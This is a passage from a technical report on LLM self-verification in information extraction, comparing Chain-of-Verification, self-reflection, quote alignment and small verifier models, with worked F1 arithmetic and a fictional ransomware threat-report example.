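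| Steps | Medications: precision / recall / F1 | Codes: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 0.929 / 0.928 / 0.929 | 0.544 / 0.448 / 0.487 |
| With omission | 0.881 / 0.946 / 0.913 | 0.553 / 0.501 / 0.517 |
| With pruning | 0.949 / 0.916 / 0.932 | 0.557 / 0.451 / 0.504 |
| All steps | 0.942 / 0.928 / 0.935 | 0.558 / 0.498 / 0.533 |

The omission step raised recall, and the pruning step raised precision. For medications, judging from the figures, the omission step added about 18 correct names and 57 wrong ones for every 1,000 in the gold annotation. Pruning then removed most of the wrong names, but it also removed as many correct ones as the omission step had added, so recall returned to its starting value.

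On the longer discharge summaries, the omission step alone raised F1 by 0.030 and pruning alone by 0.017. Looking for missing items is a second attempt at extraction, so much of the omission step's gain may come from letting the model try again. Gero and colleagues did not compare their method with extracting several times and merging the lists. They did test putting all the instructions into one long prompt, which scored slightly worse than the plain extraction prompt, so better instructions alone don't explain the gain.

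They also compared the model's quotes with passages that people had marked as describing treatments. These passages made up less than 3.7% of the text, yet 93% of GPT-4's quotes overlapped with one. This makes the quotes useful to a reviewer, but the model can still quote a relevant passage in support of a wrong conclusion.

### Checking without sight of the draft

In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the revised list.

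Dhuliawala and colleagues wanted to know what the model should be able to see while it answers. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so a false statement in the draft makes the same false statement more likely in the answer. They compared a joint version, which writes and answers the questions in one call with the draft in view, with two versions that hide the draft. The table gives the precision of the final lists for two kinds of question, people by profession and birthplace, and members of Wikipedia categories such as Mexican animated horror films:

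| Version | Birthplace lists | Category lists |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Joint: draft in view | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Two-step: draft hidden, all questions in one call | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Factored: draft hidden, one call per question | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Hiding the draft improved precision on both. Giving each question its own call made little further difference, though it prevents one wrong answer from influencing the next.

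Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, with a precision of 0.22 compared with 0.19 on the category lists. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim put to it as a yes-or-no question, whether or not it was true. For the Norvik report, "What part did DuskLocker play in the attack?" is therefore probably a better check than "Did the attackers use DuskLocker?"

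In extraction, the model still needs the document to answer, so the pipeline can hide only the list and the reasoning behind it. With one call per question, the model rereads the report for every name. Checking twenty names against the full Norvik report, with 300 tokens of instructions each time, takes about 177,000 input tokens, or $1.41 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Prompt caching reduces this to about 17 cents.

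The two-step version was more precise but gave fewer right answers. On the birthplace lists, it cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. The second reduction is more than a third of the right names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small.

### The arithmetic of a check

How well a check works depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong items it rejects, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct items it rejects. If we treat the final birthplace lists as filtered drafts, the catch rate was 77% and the false-alarm rate was 36%.

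Suppose a list has *C* correct and *W* wrong items, and a check has the catch rate *c* and the false-alarm rate *f*. It keeps *C*(1 − *f*) correct items and *W*(1 − *c*) wrong ones, so:

precision after the check = *C*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*C*(1 − *f*) + *W*(1 − *c*)]

recall after the check = recall before × (1 − *f*)

Take a check that catches 60% of wrong items and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table applies it to two lists of 100 items, each scored against a gold annotation of 100:

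| | 80 correct, 20 wrong | 99 correct, 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items removed | 12 | 0.6 |
| Correct items removed | 4 | 4.95 |
| Precision | 80% → 90.5% | 99% → 99.6% |
| Recall | 80% → 76% | 99% → 94% |
| F1 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.97 |

The same check removes three wrong items for every correct one from the first list, but about eight correct items for every wrong one from the second. This is because the second list contains almost no wrong items.

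There is a simple test for whether a check raises F1. The formula for F1 can be rewritten as

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (number of extracted items + number of gold items)

If the check removes *r* correct and *w* wrong items, TP falls by *r* and the number of extracted items falls by *r* + *w*. Comparing the new F1 with the old one shows that it rises only if

*r* ÷ (*r* + *w*) < F1 ÷ 2

The check raises F1 only if the share of correct items among those removed is less than half the F1 before the check. On the first list, 4 of the 16 removed items were correct, or 25%, which is below the limit of 40%. On the second, 89% were correct, far above the limit of 49.5%.

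The rule is reversed for a search for omissions, which raises F1 only if the share of added items that are correct is more than half the F1 score before the search. In the medication test, 18 of the 75 added names (24%) were correct, which was below the 46% threshold, so F1 fell.

F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally, but a user may not want to. If an analyst reviews the list anyway, they can delete a wrong name in seconds but may never recover a correct name that the check removed, so even a check that raises F1 could do harm. If a program automatically blocks the network addresses on the list, a false positive may be the worse mistake.

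Only 299 of every 1,000 items that Qian's low-cost models extracted were relevant to the attack. The same check would leave about 284 relevant items and 280 irrelevant ones, raising precision from 30% to 50%. This assumes the model can catch 60% of irrelevant background mentions, which may be harder to catch than invented names.

### Measured gains in 2025 and 2026

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that clearly improved precision, and shows where the improvement came from. The system used Llama 3.1 8B to search 578 clinical notes for six symptoms that can point to bowel cancer, and for a family history of the disease. The model labelled each finding as present or absent and quoted its evidence. A program then compared the quote with the note, and the same model judged whether the passage supported the finding for that patient. If a claim failed, the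 model proposed a correction and the check ran again, up to five times.

Precision rose from 0.764 to 0.849, while recall barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.702. These figures imply that the number of false positives fell from about 153 to 88. The gain was very uneven across the six symptoms:

| Symptom | Precision before → after | Labels corrected | Correct labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal pain | 0.47 → 0.65 | 43 | 8 |
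| Abdominal pain | 0.79 → 0.84 | 21 | 9 |
| Rectal bleeding | 0.80 → 0.94 | 20 | 1 |
| Weight loss | 0.89 → 0.87 | 1 | 3 |
| Constipation | 0.91 → 0.93 | 4 | 5 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.94 → 0.91 | 2 | 7 |

For the three symptoms where precision started below 0.85, the process corrected 84 labels and made 18 correct ones wrong. For the other three, it corrected 7 and made 15 wrong, and F1 fell slightly on each. This matches what the arithmetic predicts and suggests checking only the kinds of entity that the model often gets wrong.

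Most of the errors the check flagged would have passed a text search. Of the 367 claims it sent back, 222 had failed the judgement of meaning, and only 8 had a quote the program could not match to the note. In one case, the model had marked abdominal pain as present and quoted a sentence about bright red blood after a bowel movement. The quote was accurate but described rectal bleeding. The check caught the mismatch, and the model corrected the label.

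Looking for omissions worked much less well. In a side experiment, Hooman and colleagues had the model recheck 571 "absent" labels it had been uncertain about. Of these, 53 were real omissions. The model recovered 5 of them but added 35 new false positives, so F1 fell from 0.769 to 0.753. Only an eighth of the additions were correct, far below the roughly 38% needed to raise F1.

The main result is encouraging for self-verification, but the method tested combines a model's judgement with text matching, handwritten rules and repeated correction. The notes were also short, with a median of 383 tokens, so a model could easily reread the whole note.

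*Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (Wang, 2026) tested a simpler check, which had almost no effect on F1. Google's Gemma 4 extracted people, places, organisations, dates and events from 214 tweets that were difficult for a smaller model. In a second call for each item, the model received the tweet and the definition of the type, and answered whether the item belonged to that type. Items were removed if the answer was no. Recall fell from 71.7% to 70.2%, precision rose, and F1 stayed within 0.03 points of 67.7%.

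These scores imply that the check removed about 6 correct items and 12 wrong ones from a list of more than 430. A third of the removed items were correct, which is almost exactly the share that leaves F1 unchanged. Gemma caught only about 8% of its own mistakes.

The effect of self-verification can also depend on the type of entity. *Generative AI for Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Language Nepali* (2025) reports that, in a test on 100 Nepali examples, self-verification raised precision with little loss of recall for people and places, but a marked loss for dates.

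Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested self-reflection on full research papers. Three models extracted data from 58 reports of clinical trials, including sample sizes, results and possible sources of bias. Each model then received its own answers and the original paper, with instructions to find and correct mistakes and explain every change. The table compares this with two other ways of improving the first extraction:

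| Method | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | +1.8 points | +0.1 points |
| Merging the answers of three models | +5.9 points | +2.0 points |
| Prompts written for each medical topic | +14.8 points | −0.8 points |

Missing values made up 87.8% of all errors, and precision was already high, so a check on the extracted values had few errors to remove. The topic-specific prompts addressed the missing values directly by naming the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip. Improving the first prompt also helped more than the check in Wang's test, where adding forty similar examples raised F1 by almost 10 points.

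The self-reflection prompt also showed each model its previous answers, and the Chain-of-Verification version that did this performed worst. A design with separate questions might have found more, but the benchmark did not include one.

In a small experiment in *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025), F1 for extracting the onset of a patient's symptoms rose from 0.86 to 0.94 when the worked examples in the prompt included a verification step. But the result covers only one type of entity, and the model did the checking within its original answer rather than in a separate call.

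Many newer models check their own answers without being told. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The newer models gained very little from a separate check of their own work. The researchers suggest that these models had already made the corrections a second call would make. If this also holds for extraction, the gains from 2023 overstate what the same method would add to a current model.

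The measure of success used by Lu and colleagues also overstates the benefit of checking extracted items. They define verifier gain as the precision of the accepted answers minus the model's original accuracy. For the list with 80 correct items, the gain would be 10.5 points, but this figure does not count the correct items that the check rejected. In mathematics, a model can replace a rejected answer by trying the problem again, whereas a correct name rejected by an extraction check is not replaced.

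### What the check has to work with

Rechecking an answer is more useful if it brings in new information. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) describes a method in which a model reconsiders uncertain answers to medical questions using SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms. With the catalogue, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. When the model reconsidered its earlier reasoning without the catalogue, there was no significant gain, but this test used only 100 questions and could have missed a small effect.

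In a two-step pipeline, the most useful information is usually the original document, because the extraction pass may have seen only a summary. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, took 819 news summaries from a test set built by altering names and relations, and had GPT-4o mini correct them. It used either Chain-of-Verification or RARR, a similar method. Another model then estimated the probability that each corrected summary contradicted a correct one. These are the averages:

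| Source of the answers | Chain-of-Verification | RARR |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 42% | 40% |
| Web search, best result | 34% | 30% |
| The original article | 18% | 19% |

Checking against the original article instead of the model's own knowledge reduced the estimated contradictions by more than half. For the Norvik report, this supports checking each name against the full text rather than the summary, which is easy with a modern context window.

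The same study shows that letting the model rewrite its answer after the check is risky. One summary had been altered to say that a James Webb Space Telescope picture had helped biologists instead of astronomers. Chain-of-Verification detected the error but replaced the summary with a short explanation of the telescope's purpose. RARR, whose prompts include six worked examples, stayed much closer to the original wording. An extraction pipeline can avoid this problem by letting the check only keep or delete items.

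If the pipeline does need a written answer, the choice of model can matter more than the check. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to state only the claims it is given. Using this model in a Chain-of-Verification pipeline raised precision on a birthplace task from 65.9% to 86.0%. Both figures include a verification step, so the improvement comes from the new model rather than from checking.

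The prompt can also list the mistakes to expect. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a check on personal attributes that a model extracted from conversations. The researchers studied the typical errors, then rewrote the prompt to warn against over-generalising and drawing conclusions from too little evidence. With most models, the check then caught significantly more unsupported attributes. A prompt for threat reports could similarly warn about malware mentioned in connection with older attacks, rival groups or code comparisons, though a stricter prompt may cause more false alarms.

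### Tests that cannot measure self-verification

Some published scores for self-verification do not predict how it would perform in real use, because the model was given the correct answer during the check. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a self-verification step reached about 90% accuracy on FEVER, a set of factual claims to confirm or refute, and tied for the lowest hallucination rate, 11%, on a set of general questions. But the prompt for the check contained the correct answer from the test set, along with the model's own answer and supporting documents, so the model only had to compare two answers. In a real pipeline, the correct answer isn't available for the check, since finding it is the purpose of the extraction.

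Another evaluation design reviews only items that passed the check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician reviewed ten facts that a model had extracted from medical consultations and found that the quoted evidence supported all ten. The pipeline's own check had also approved all ten, as would a check that approves everything. The paper points out that this agreement doesn't show whether the check catches bad facts, because the sample contained no facts that the check had rejected.

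Very small numbers of errors cause a similar problem. aCTIon's self-check reported no errors, but even if it had missed exactly two invented names, a check that catches 60% of errors would miss both 16% of the time (0.4²). If 1% of extracted items are wrong, developers need about 3,000 labelled items to get 30 errors for measuring the catch rate. They can get enough errors faster by planting false names in the list, but a model might reject a planted name more easily than one it produced itself.

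## Why does a model approve its own mistakes?

When Gemma checked the items it had extracted from Nepali tweets, it rejected only about 8% of the wrong ones. The problem has been known since at least 2023, when *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al.) reported that models struggle to verify their own reasoning without outside feedback and often make their answers worse when they try to correct them.

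Later work suggests that models find it harder to notice a mistake than to repair it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told eight models which of their answers were wrong. The models had written their reasoning as separate steps, and they had to find the first faulty step and continue from the one before it. This raised accuracy by 20% to 40%, but in a real extraction task nobody tells the model which items are wrong.

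A model can approve its own mistake because it misreads the document the same way twice, or because it checks whether a name is present when it should judge whether the name is relevant. It can also overlook information missing from the extraction, or rely on a summary that already contains the error.

### Misreading the same passage twice

A model doesn't get better at reading the document when it is called a second time. If it mistook the comparison with DuskLocker for part of the attack during extraction, it may well make the same mistake during the check.

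*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with questions about medical images. Six small open-weight models answered the questions, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh call. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

To test whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the judge had written it itself.

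Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a model accepts half of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept 2.32 ÷ 3.32, or 70%, of its own wrong answers and catch 30%. With a ratio of 8.53, it would accept 8.53 ÷ 9.53, or 90%, and catch 10%.

Part of the effect is a general preference for familiar answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own right answers by 5 to 14 percentage points. The preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers on average, but this difference ranged from −7 to +26 points across the six models.

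Hiding the earlier answer helped little. When the models answered the same question again without seeing their first answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a stricter count, only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers became right. Hiding the first answer had worked better in Chain-of-Verification, where the models only had to recall facts, whereas here they had to interpret the same image again.

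Repeating the check made little difference either. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved, and at most 6% ended up right.

These figures probably overstate the problem for text extraction. Medical images are unusually difficult for such models, which accepted wrong answers about them at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher than for everyday images. In a threat report, the evidence is text that the model can quote.

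The same tendency appears with text, though. Lu and colleagues found that models accepted each other's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more alike. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. The tasks covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, so the size of the effect in extraction is unknown.

Developers could measure how much a model favours its own answers by having two models check each other's wrong items as well as their own. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows why testing only one model as a checker could mislead them. Experts graded 1,860 steps in mathematical solutions by three models, and the models then graded the same steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's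 low score may reflect errors that were harder to spot rather than favouritism.

### Mistaking a mention for a use

aCTIon's check asked only whether a name was present in the report. A better prompt asks whether the name belongs to the attack, but a model may still approve almost any name that the report mentions. Qian had two low-cost models judge whether the items they had extracted were related to the attack:

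| Share judged to be related | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the gold annotation | 93.3% | 87.1% |
| False positives that the report mentions | 92.5% | 50.1% |

DeepSeek's check hardly distinguishes right items from wrong ones. Suppose it reviews 1,000 items, of which 127 match the gold annotation, the same proportion as in Qian's breakdown. At these rates, it would keep 118 right items and 808 wrong ones, raising precision from 12.7% to only 12.8%. GLM's check would keep 111 right items and 437 wrong ones, raising precision to 20.2%.

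GLM's check is probably better than this suggests, because some of the false positives are relevant names that the gold annotation left out. In Qian's breakdown, these make up about 23% of the false positives that the report mentions. If the same share applies here, and GLM approved these names as often as it approved gold items, it would have approved about 39% of the true background mentions and caught about 61%. With the same adjustment, DeepSeek's catch rate is still only about 8%.

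Both models had the same task, so the choice of question does not fully explain the difference. Qian recommends that, before using a verifier, people test it on irrelevant names that appear in the text. For threat reports, such a test would include names like DuskLocker and LockBit 2.0. Qian did not run the self-verification test on the more capable GPT-6.1-Sol.

A more specific question may help, but it can also cause more false alarms. In Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck method, the model first identifies a detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival. It then looks for that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and picks the answer that the observation supports. For DuskLocker, the question might be whether the attackers ran the program or the report only compares its ransom note with SaltCrab's.

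MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to about 40%. But the published averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. Rejecting 38% of right answers would be a serious problem in extraction.

Qian also tested how easily one false sentence could change what the models extracted. Each of 45 test cases received a single added sentence, written in the style of the report:

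| Added sentence | Model's response | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties a false vulnerability to the attack | Includes it | 95.6% | 100% |
| Blames another organisation | Accepts the claim | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Retracts the real vulnerability | Drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Mentions a fake vulnerability but calls it unrelated | Includes it | 26.7% | 4.5% |

A model told to use only the report should normally accept what the report states, so the first three responses are not really reading errors. These results show that checking an item against a document cannot reveal a mistake in the document itself.

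The last row does show a reading error, because the added sentence said that the vulnerability had nothing to do with the case. DeepSeek still included the vulnerability in 12 of the 45 cases, with an average stated confidence of 98 out of 100, so asking the model how sure it was would not have exposed these errors. Qian reports that self-verification did not solve the problem either.

### Overlooking what is missing

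Models are much worse at finding omissions, such as GlassMoth, than at spotting false statements.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared the two abilities using explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations. They removed a step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. They then asked 800 people and six models whether the reasoning contained an error:

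| Planted error | Noticed by people | Noticed by models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

Repeating the question didn't help much. In a follow-up with five calls per explanation, the check detected the contradictions every time, but 58% of the missing steps went undetected in all five calls.

The prompt strongly affected how many missing steps the check found. The check found 31% of them with a general question about errors, and 79% with a description of the possible types of error, without raising more false alarms. It found 90% with a question specifically about omissions, but also reported an error in half of the flawless explanations.

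*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests a task closer to extraction than finding a missing step in a short argument. Models compared transcripts of medical consultations with notes in which the researchers had removed, added or altered one fact. The researchers measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the intact version, with 0.5 equivalent to chance. Across eight versions of the check, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

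In this test, neither rewording the prompt nor combining several votes made the check useful for finding omissions. The check worked better when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, so it missed almost two thirds of them. It also flagged 6.2% of the complete notes.

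For the Norvik report, the model would list every program in the text, then decide whether the attackers used it and whether the first list already includes it. This could recover GlassMoth, but only if the model notices the name while making the second list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding a missing item is the same problem as writing the list. In their tests, models that reviewed a list found planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

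*AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests why a model may overlook omissions in its own output. It tests whether models can identify what was removed from a document when given both the original and the edited copy. Models did poorly, possibly because a deleted passage leaves no tokens in the copy for the model to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results substantially. An extraction pipeline can't mark the gaps in its list because their locations are unknown.

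### Checking against a summary that is already wrong

The condensing pass can introduce an error that looks correct to every later step. Suppose the summary turns the Norvik report's comparison of SaltCrab and DuskLocker into "SaltCrab, which uses DuskLocker, encrypted the remaining files." The extraction pass then lists DuskLocker as part of the attack, which is a reasonable reading of the summary. The result of the check depends on which text the model reads:

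| Text | Evidence about DuskLocker | Correct verdict on that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | SaltCrab uses it to encrypt files | Keep |
| Full report | Its ransom note is similar, but the two share no code | Remove |

A more capable model would not help if it read only the summary, because the summary supports the wrong answer. Asking for a quotation would not help either, since the model could copy the false sentence exactly. Catching the error requires reading the passage in the full report and judging what it means.

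Errors like this put a limit on the catch rate. If a share *s* of the wrong items comes from errors in the summary, and the check catches a share *c* of the others, its overall catch rate against the summary is

*c* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose 5 of 20 wrong items come from the summary, and the check catches none of those and 60% of the other 15. It then removes 9 of the 20 wrong items, or 45%.

Even summaries written by experts can be unreliable references. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an audit of 98 consultation notes written by clinicians. Every note differed from its transcript in some important way, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A model checking against that note would approve the diagnosis as fact.

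Models did the audit and applied a stricter standard than a doctor needs for a concise note, so the counts probably overstate the number of clinical mistakes. The notes were also not part of an extraction pipeline, but they show how easily a condensed text can lose the uncertainty in its source.

Checking against the full report costs more than checking against the summary. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, with 300 tokens of instructions, the input for one call costs about 7 cents with the full Norvik report and 1.6 cents with the summary. The full report also contains all the background mentions that the summary left out, which could make the check less accurate for items that the summary had presented correctly.

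### When checking does work

Checking is most useful when it is easier than producing the answer. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking in mathematics and logic than in questions of factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to solve. A model needs much the same knowledge to check a factual answer as to give one.

In extraction, a model can spot an invented name fairly easily by checking it against the document. Deciding whether a name is only a background mention largely requires the same judgment as the original extraction, so the model may repeat its mistake.

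Strong models can also check their own difficult work. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally better at judging the steps in their own solutions than at writing correct ones. However, this is fairly easy to achieve. If 60% of a model's steps are correct, it can judge 60% of them correctly by approving everything. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

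GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 87% across all three models' solutions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. The weakest models in the study approved almost every step.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* includes a task that resembles extraction more closely. Models had to list which of 15 words matched a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. As Qwen2.5 models got larger, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.48 when they wrote the whole list at once, and from 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged each word separately. The advantage of judging words separately shrank from 0.26 to 0.01 when GPT-5.1 could reason before answering. A separate check may therefore add little for a reasoning model if the rule is clear, but whether a report treats a program as background is less clear-cut.

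Training can make models better at checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded three small Qwen2.5 models for correctly judging their own solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers then tested them on another model's solutions and compared them with versions trained only to solve problems:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
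|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The smallest model gained the most. Learning to solve problems did not reliably make the models better at checking, and the two kinds of training had nearly the same effect on the 7-billion-parameter model.

After the training, the smallest model could also use its own verdicts to choose among several answers. Adding these verdicts to a majority vote raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on one set of problems and from 25.8% to 27.2% on another. Before the training, the same method made almost no difference on those sets and lowered accuracy on a third by 3.6 points.

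This training relied on problems with known answers, so a program could score each of the model's verdicts. A similar method for extraction would need a large, complete gold annotation. If the annotation listed only the primary entities of each attack, as Qian's does, the training would reward the model for rejecting PaperLatch and GlassMoth.

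## Which other checks catch errors that self-verification misses?

A model that misread a passage during extraction will often misread it again when it checks the result. A pipeline can instead leave the check to a simple program, a small model trained for that task, a large model from another developer, or a person. The table lists these options from cheapest to most expensive and applies them to the errors in the Norvik report: the invented name HarbourLock, the background mention DuskLocker and the missing program GlassMoth.

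| Check | HarbourLock (invented) | DuskLocker | GlassMoth (missing) | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact name | Caught | Missed | Missed | Almost nothing |
| Align a quoted passage with the report | Caught if the quote is also invented | Missed | Missed | Almost nothing |
| Small model that judges the passage | Usually caught | Possible, if the question is about its role in the attack | Missed | Under a cent, after about two hours of labelling |
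| Large model from another developer | Usually caught | Depends on the model and the question | Missed | About $2 |
| Human review | Caught | Caught if the reviewer reads enough context | Found only by rereading the report | Hours of work |

GlassMoth isn't on the extracted list, so only another search of the report can find it.

### Searching for the name

The easiest check is to look up each extracted name in the document. Popovič, Kangen and colleagues (2025), in *DocIE@XLLM25*, used it to build a collection of about 5,000 annotated Wikipedia abstracts. Their program also checked that every relation referred to an entity already on the list. Names that did not occur in the text were a less common failure than malformed output and relations that pointed to the wrong entity.

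On the Norvik report, the search would reject HarbourLock but accept DuskLocker, which the report names. It could also reject correct items. For example, if another security company called Grey Heron "Brine Fox" and the analyst's records used that name, the search would reject it. A list of aliases, like the one Qian compiled for 86 groups, could fix that. Such a list would not help with "Data Encrypted for Impact", the MITRE catalogue's term for what SaltCrab does, because a report can describe encryption in too many ways to list. For such items, a program has to look for the evidence instead of the name.

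### Aligning a quote with the document

Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPASSAGE*, describe a pipeline that does this in three steps:

1. **Extract.** The model returns each item with a short passage copied from the document. For a hearing date of 17 January 2012, it might quote "date of hearing January 17, 2012".
2. **Align.** A program finds the part of the document that best matches the quote, here "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012". It divides the number of matching characters by the length of the alignment, which gives 31 ÷ 35 = 0.886, and discards the item if the result is below 0.6.
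3. **Score.** Another model judges whether the passage supports the extracted item.

The alignment has to be approximate because models do not copy perfectly. In 5% to 10% of cases, even the best models returned quotes that an exact search could not find. They corrected scanning errors and capitalization, skipped words, and in one case changed "chambers" to the French "chambres". Llama 4 Scout made copying errors for 42% of its items.

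However, a lenient match can let through a serious change. If a model copies "the investigators found no code in common" but drops the "no", 38 of 41 characters still match, for a score of 0.93. SafePassage limits the damage by passing the document's own wording to the last step instead of the model's copy.

Alignment also checks only whether a quote is genuine, not whether it supports the extracted item. In one case, a model listed "Canada" as a location and cited the words "refugee protection division", a genuine quote that does not mention Canada. A model could likewise support HarbourLock with a genuine sentence about SaltCrab, and only the scoring step could catch that.

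### Judging whether the passage supports the item

For the scoring step, Barrow and colleagues used a natural language inference model to estimate whether the passage implies a short statement such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17".

They tested it on Canadian refugee decisions, from which nine large models had extracted dates, places, judges and similar details. An expert labelled 1,500 of the extracted items, and the researchers set aside up to 500 of these labels for training. The table compares versions of a small model called DeBERTaV3 with GPT-4.1:

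| Judge | Unsupported items caught | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, without further training | 21.0% | 31.9% |
| Trained on about 40,000 labels from GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 93.7% |
| Trained on 500 human labels | 72.4% | 95.0% |
| Trained on both | 85.7% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 87.8% |

After both kinds of training, the small model did better than GPT-4.1, which had supplied most of its labels. Checking a million items would cost less than 70 cents with the small model and roughly $2,000 with GPT-4.1. But the small model was nearly useless without training, so an organisation would need labels for its own documents and entity types. Producing the 500 human labels took about two hours, and 200 were enough to beat GPT-4.1 if the small model had already learned from GPT-4.1's labels.

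The last column depends on how many errors the list contains. If a fifth of the test items were unsupported, the figures for the best version imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%. But 95% of the items from the best extraction model, o4-mini, were supported. On that model's output, only about 73% of the same check's rejections would be correct.

The 85.7% catch rate also covers more than invented entities, because Barrow and colleagues count any item without a supporting passage as a hallucination, including a real fact with the wrong quote.

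The study also does not show that the method catches background mentions. The statement "Malware: DuskLocker" is true, so a good inference model should accept it. A better statement would be "The attackers used DuskLocker against Norvik Ports." The passage would also have to include the finding that the two programs share no code, but the study's prompt asked for only one or two words on either side of the entity. The researchers did not test longer passages or statements about an entity's role in an event.

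A small model can also decide which items need a closer look. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores facts about a user from earlier conversations. A small inference model compares each entry with the relevant part of the conversation. If it finds no support, a large model splits the entry into single facts, the small model checks each one, and the large model corrects or discards those that fail. A false alarm therefore leads to an extra call instead of the loss of a correct item. The stored entries were 94.7% accurate, the highest figure among the systems compared, though the researchers had also changed the extraction step.

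### Evidence checks on threat reports

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTI2TTP*, apply a similar idea to attack techniques. Their system, first released as TTPrint, has four stages. A model lists the separate actions in a report, and a program uses word overlap to find the sentences that describe each action. The model then proposes several techniques for each action. In a final call, it compares the sentences with MITRE's definition of each technique and scores the match from 0 to 1. The system keeps techniques that score at least 0.7.

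On 150 full reports, the system had an F1 of 87.4% with GPT-4o. A single call that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 58.0%, and Chain-of-Verification, which checked its answers against the whole report, scored 58.9%. The same model did the checking in all of these, so the better result must come from the way the system divides up the work. Removing one stage at a time gave these results:

| Version | Precision | Recall |
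|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.2% | 95.5% |
| Without the list of actions | 77.3% | 76.3% |
| Without the search for evidence sentences | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| Without the final check | 55.6% | 79.4% |

The last row makes the check look more useful than it is. Recall was 16 points lower without the check, but a check that only deletes techniques cannot raise recall. Recall probably fell because the version without the check still dropped proposals below a minimum confidence.

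The high recall comes from the broad proposals, which included 97.1% of the right techniques in a sample of 40 reports. Listing too much at first, then deleting what the evidence doesn't support, is the most promising approach to omissions like GlassMoth.

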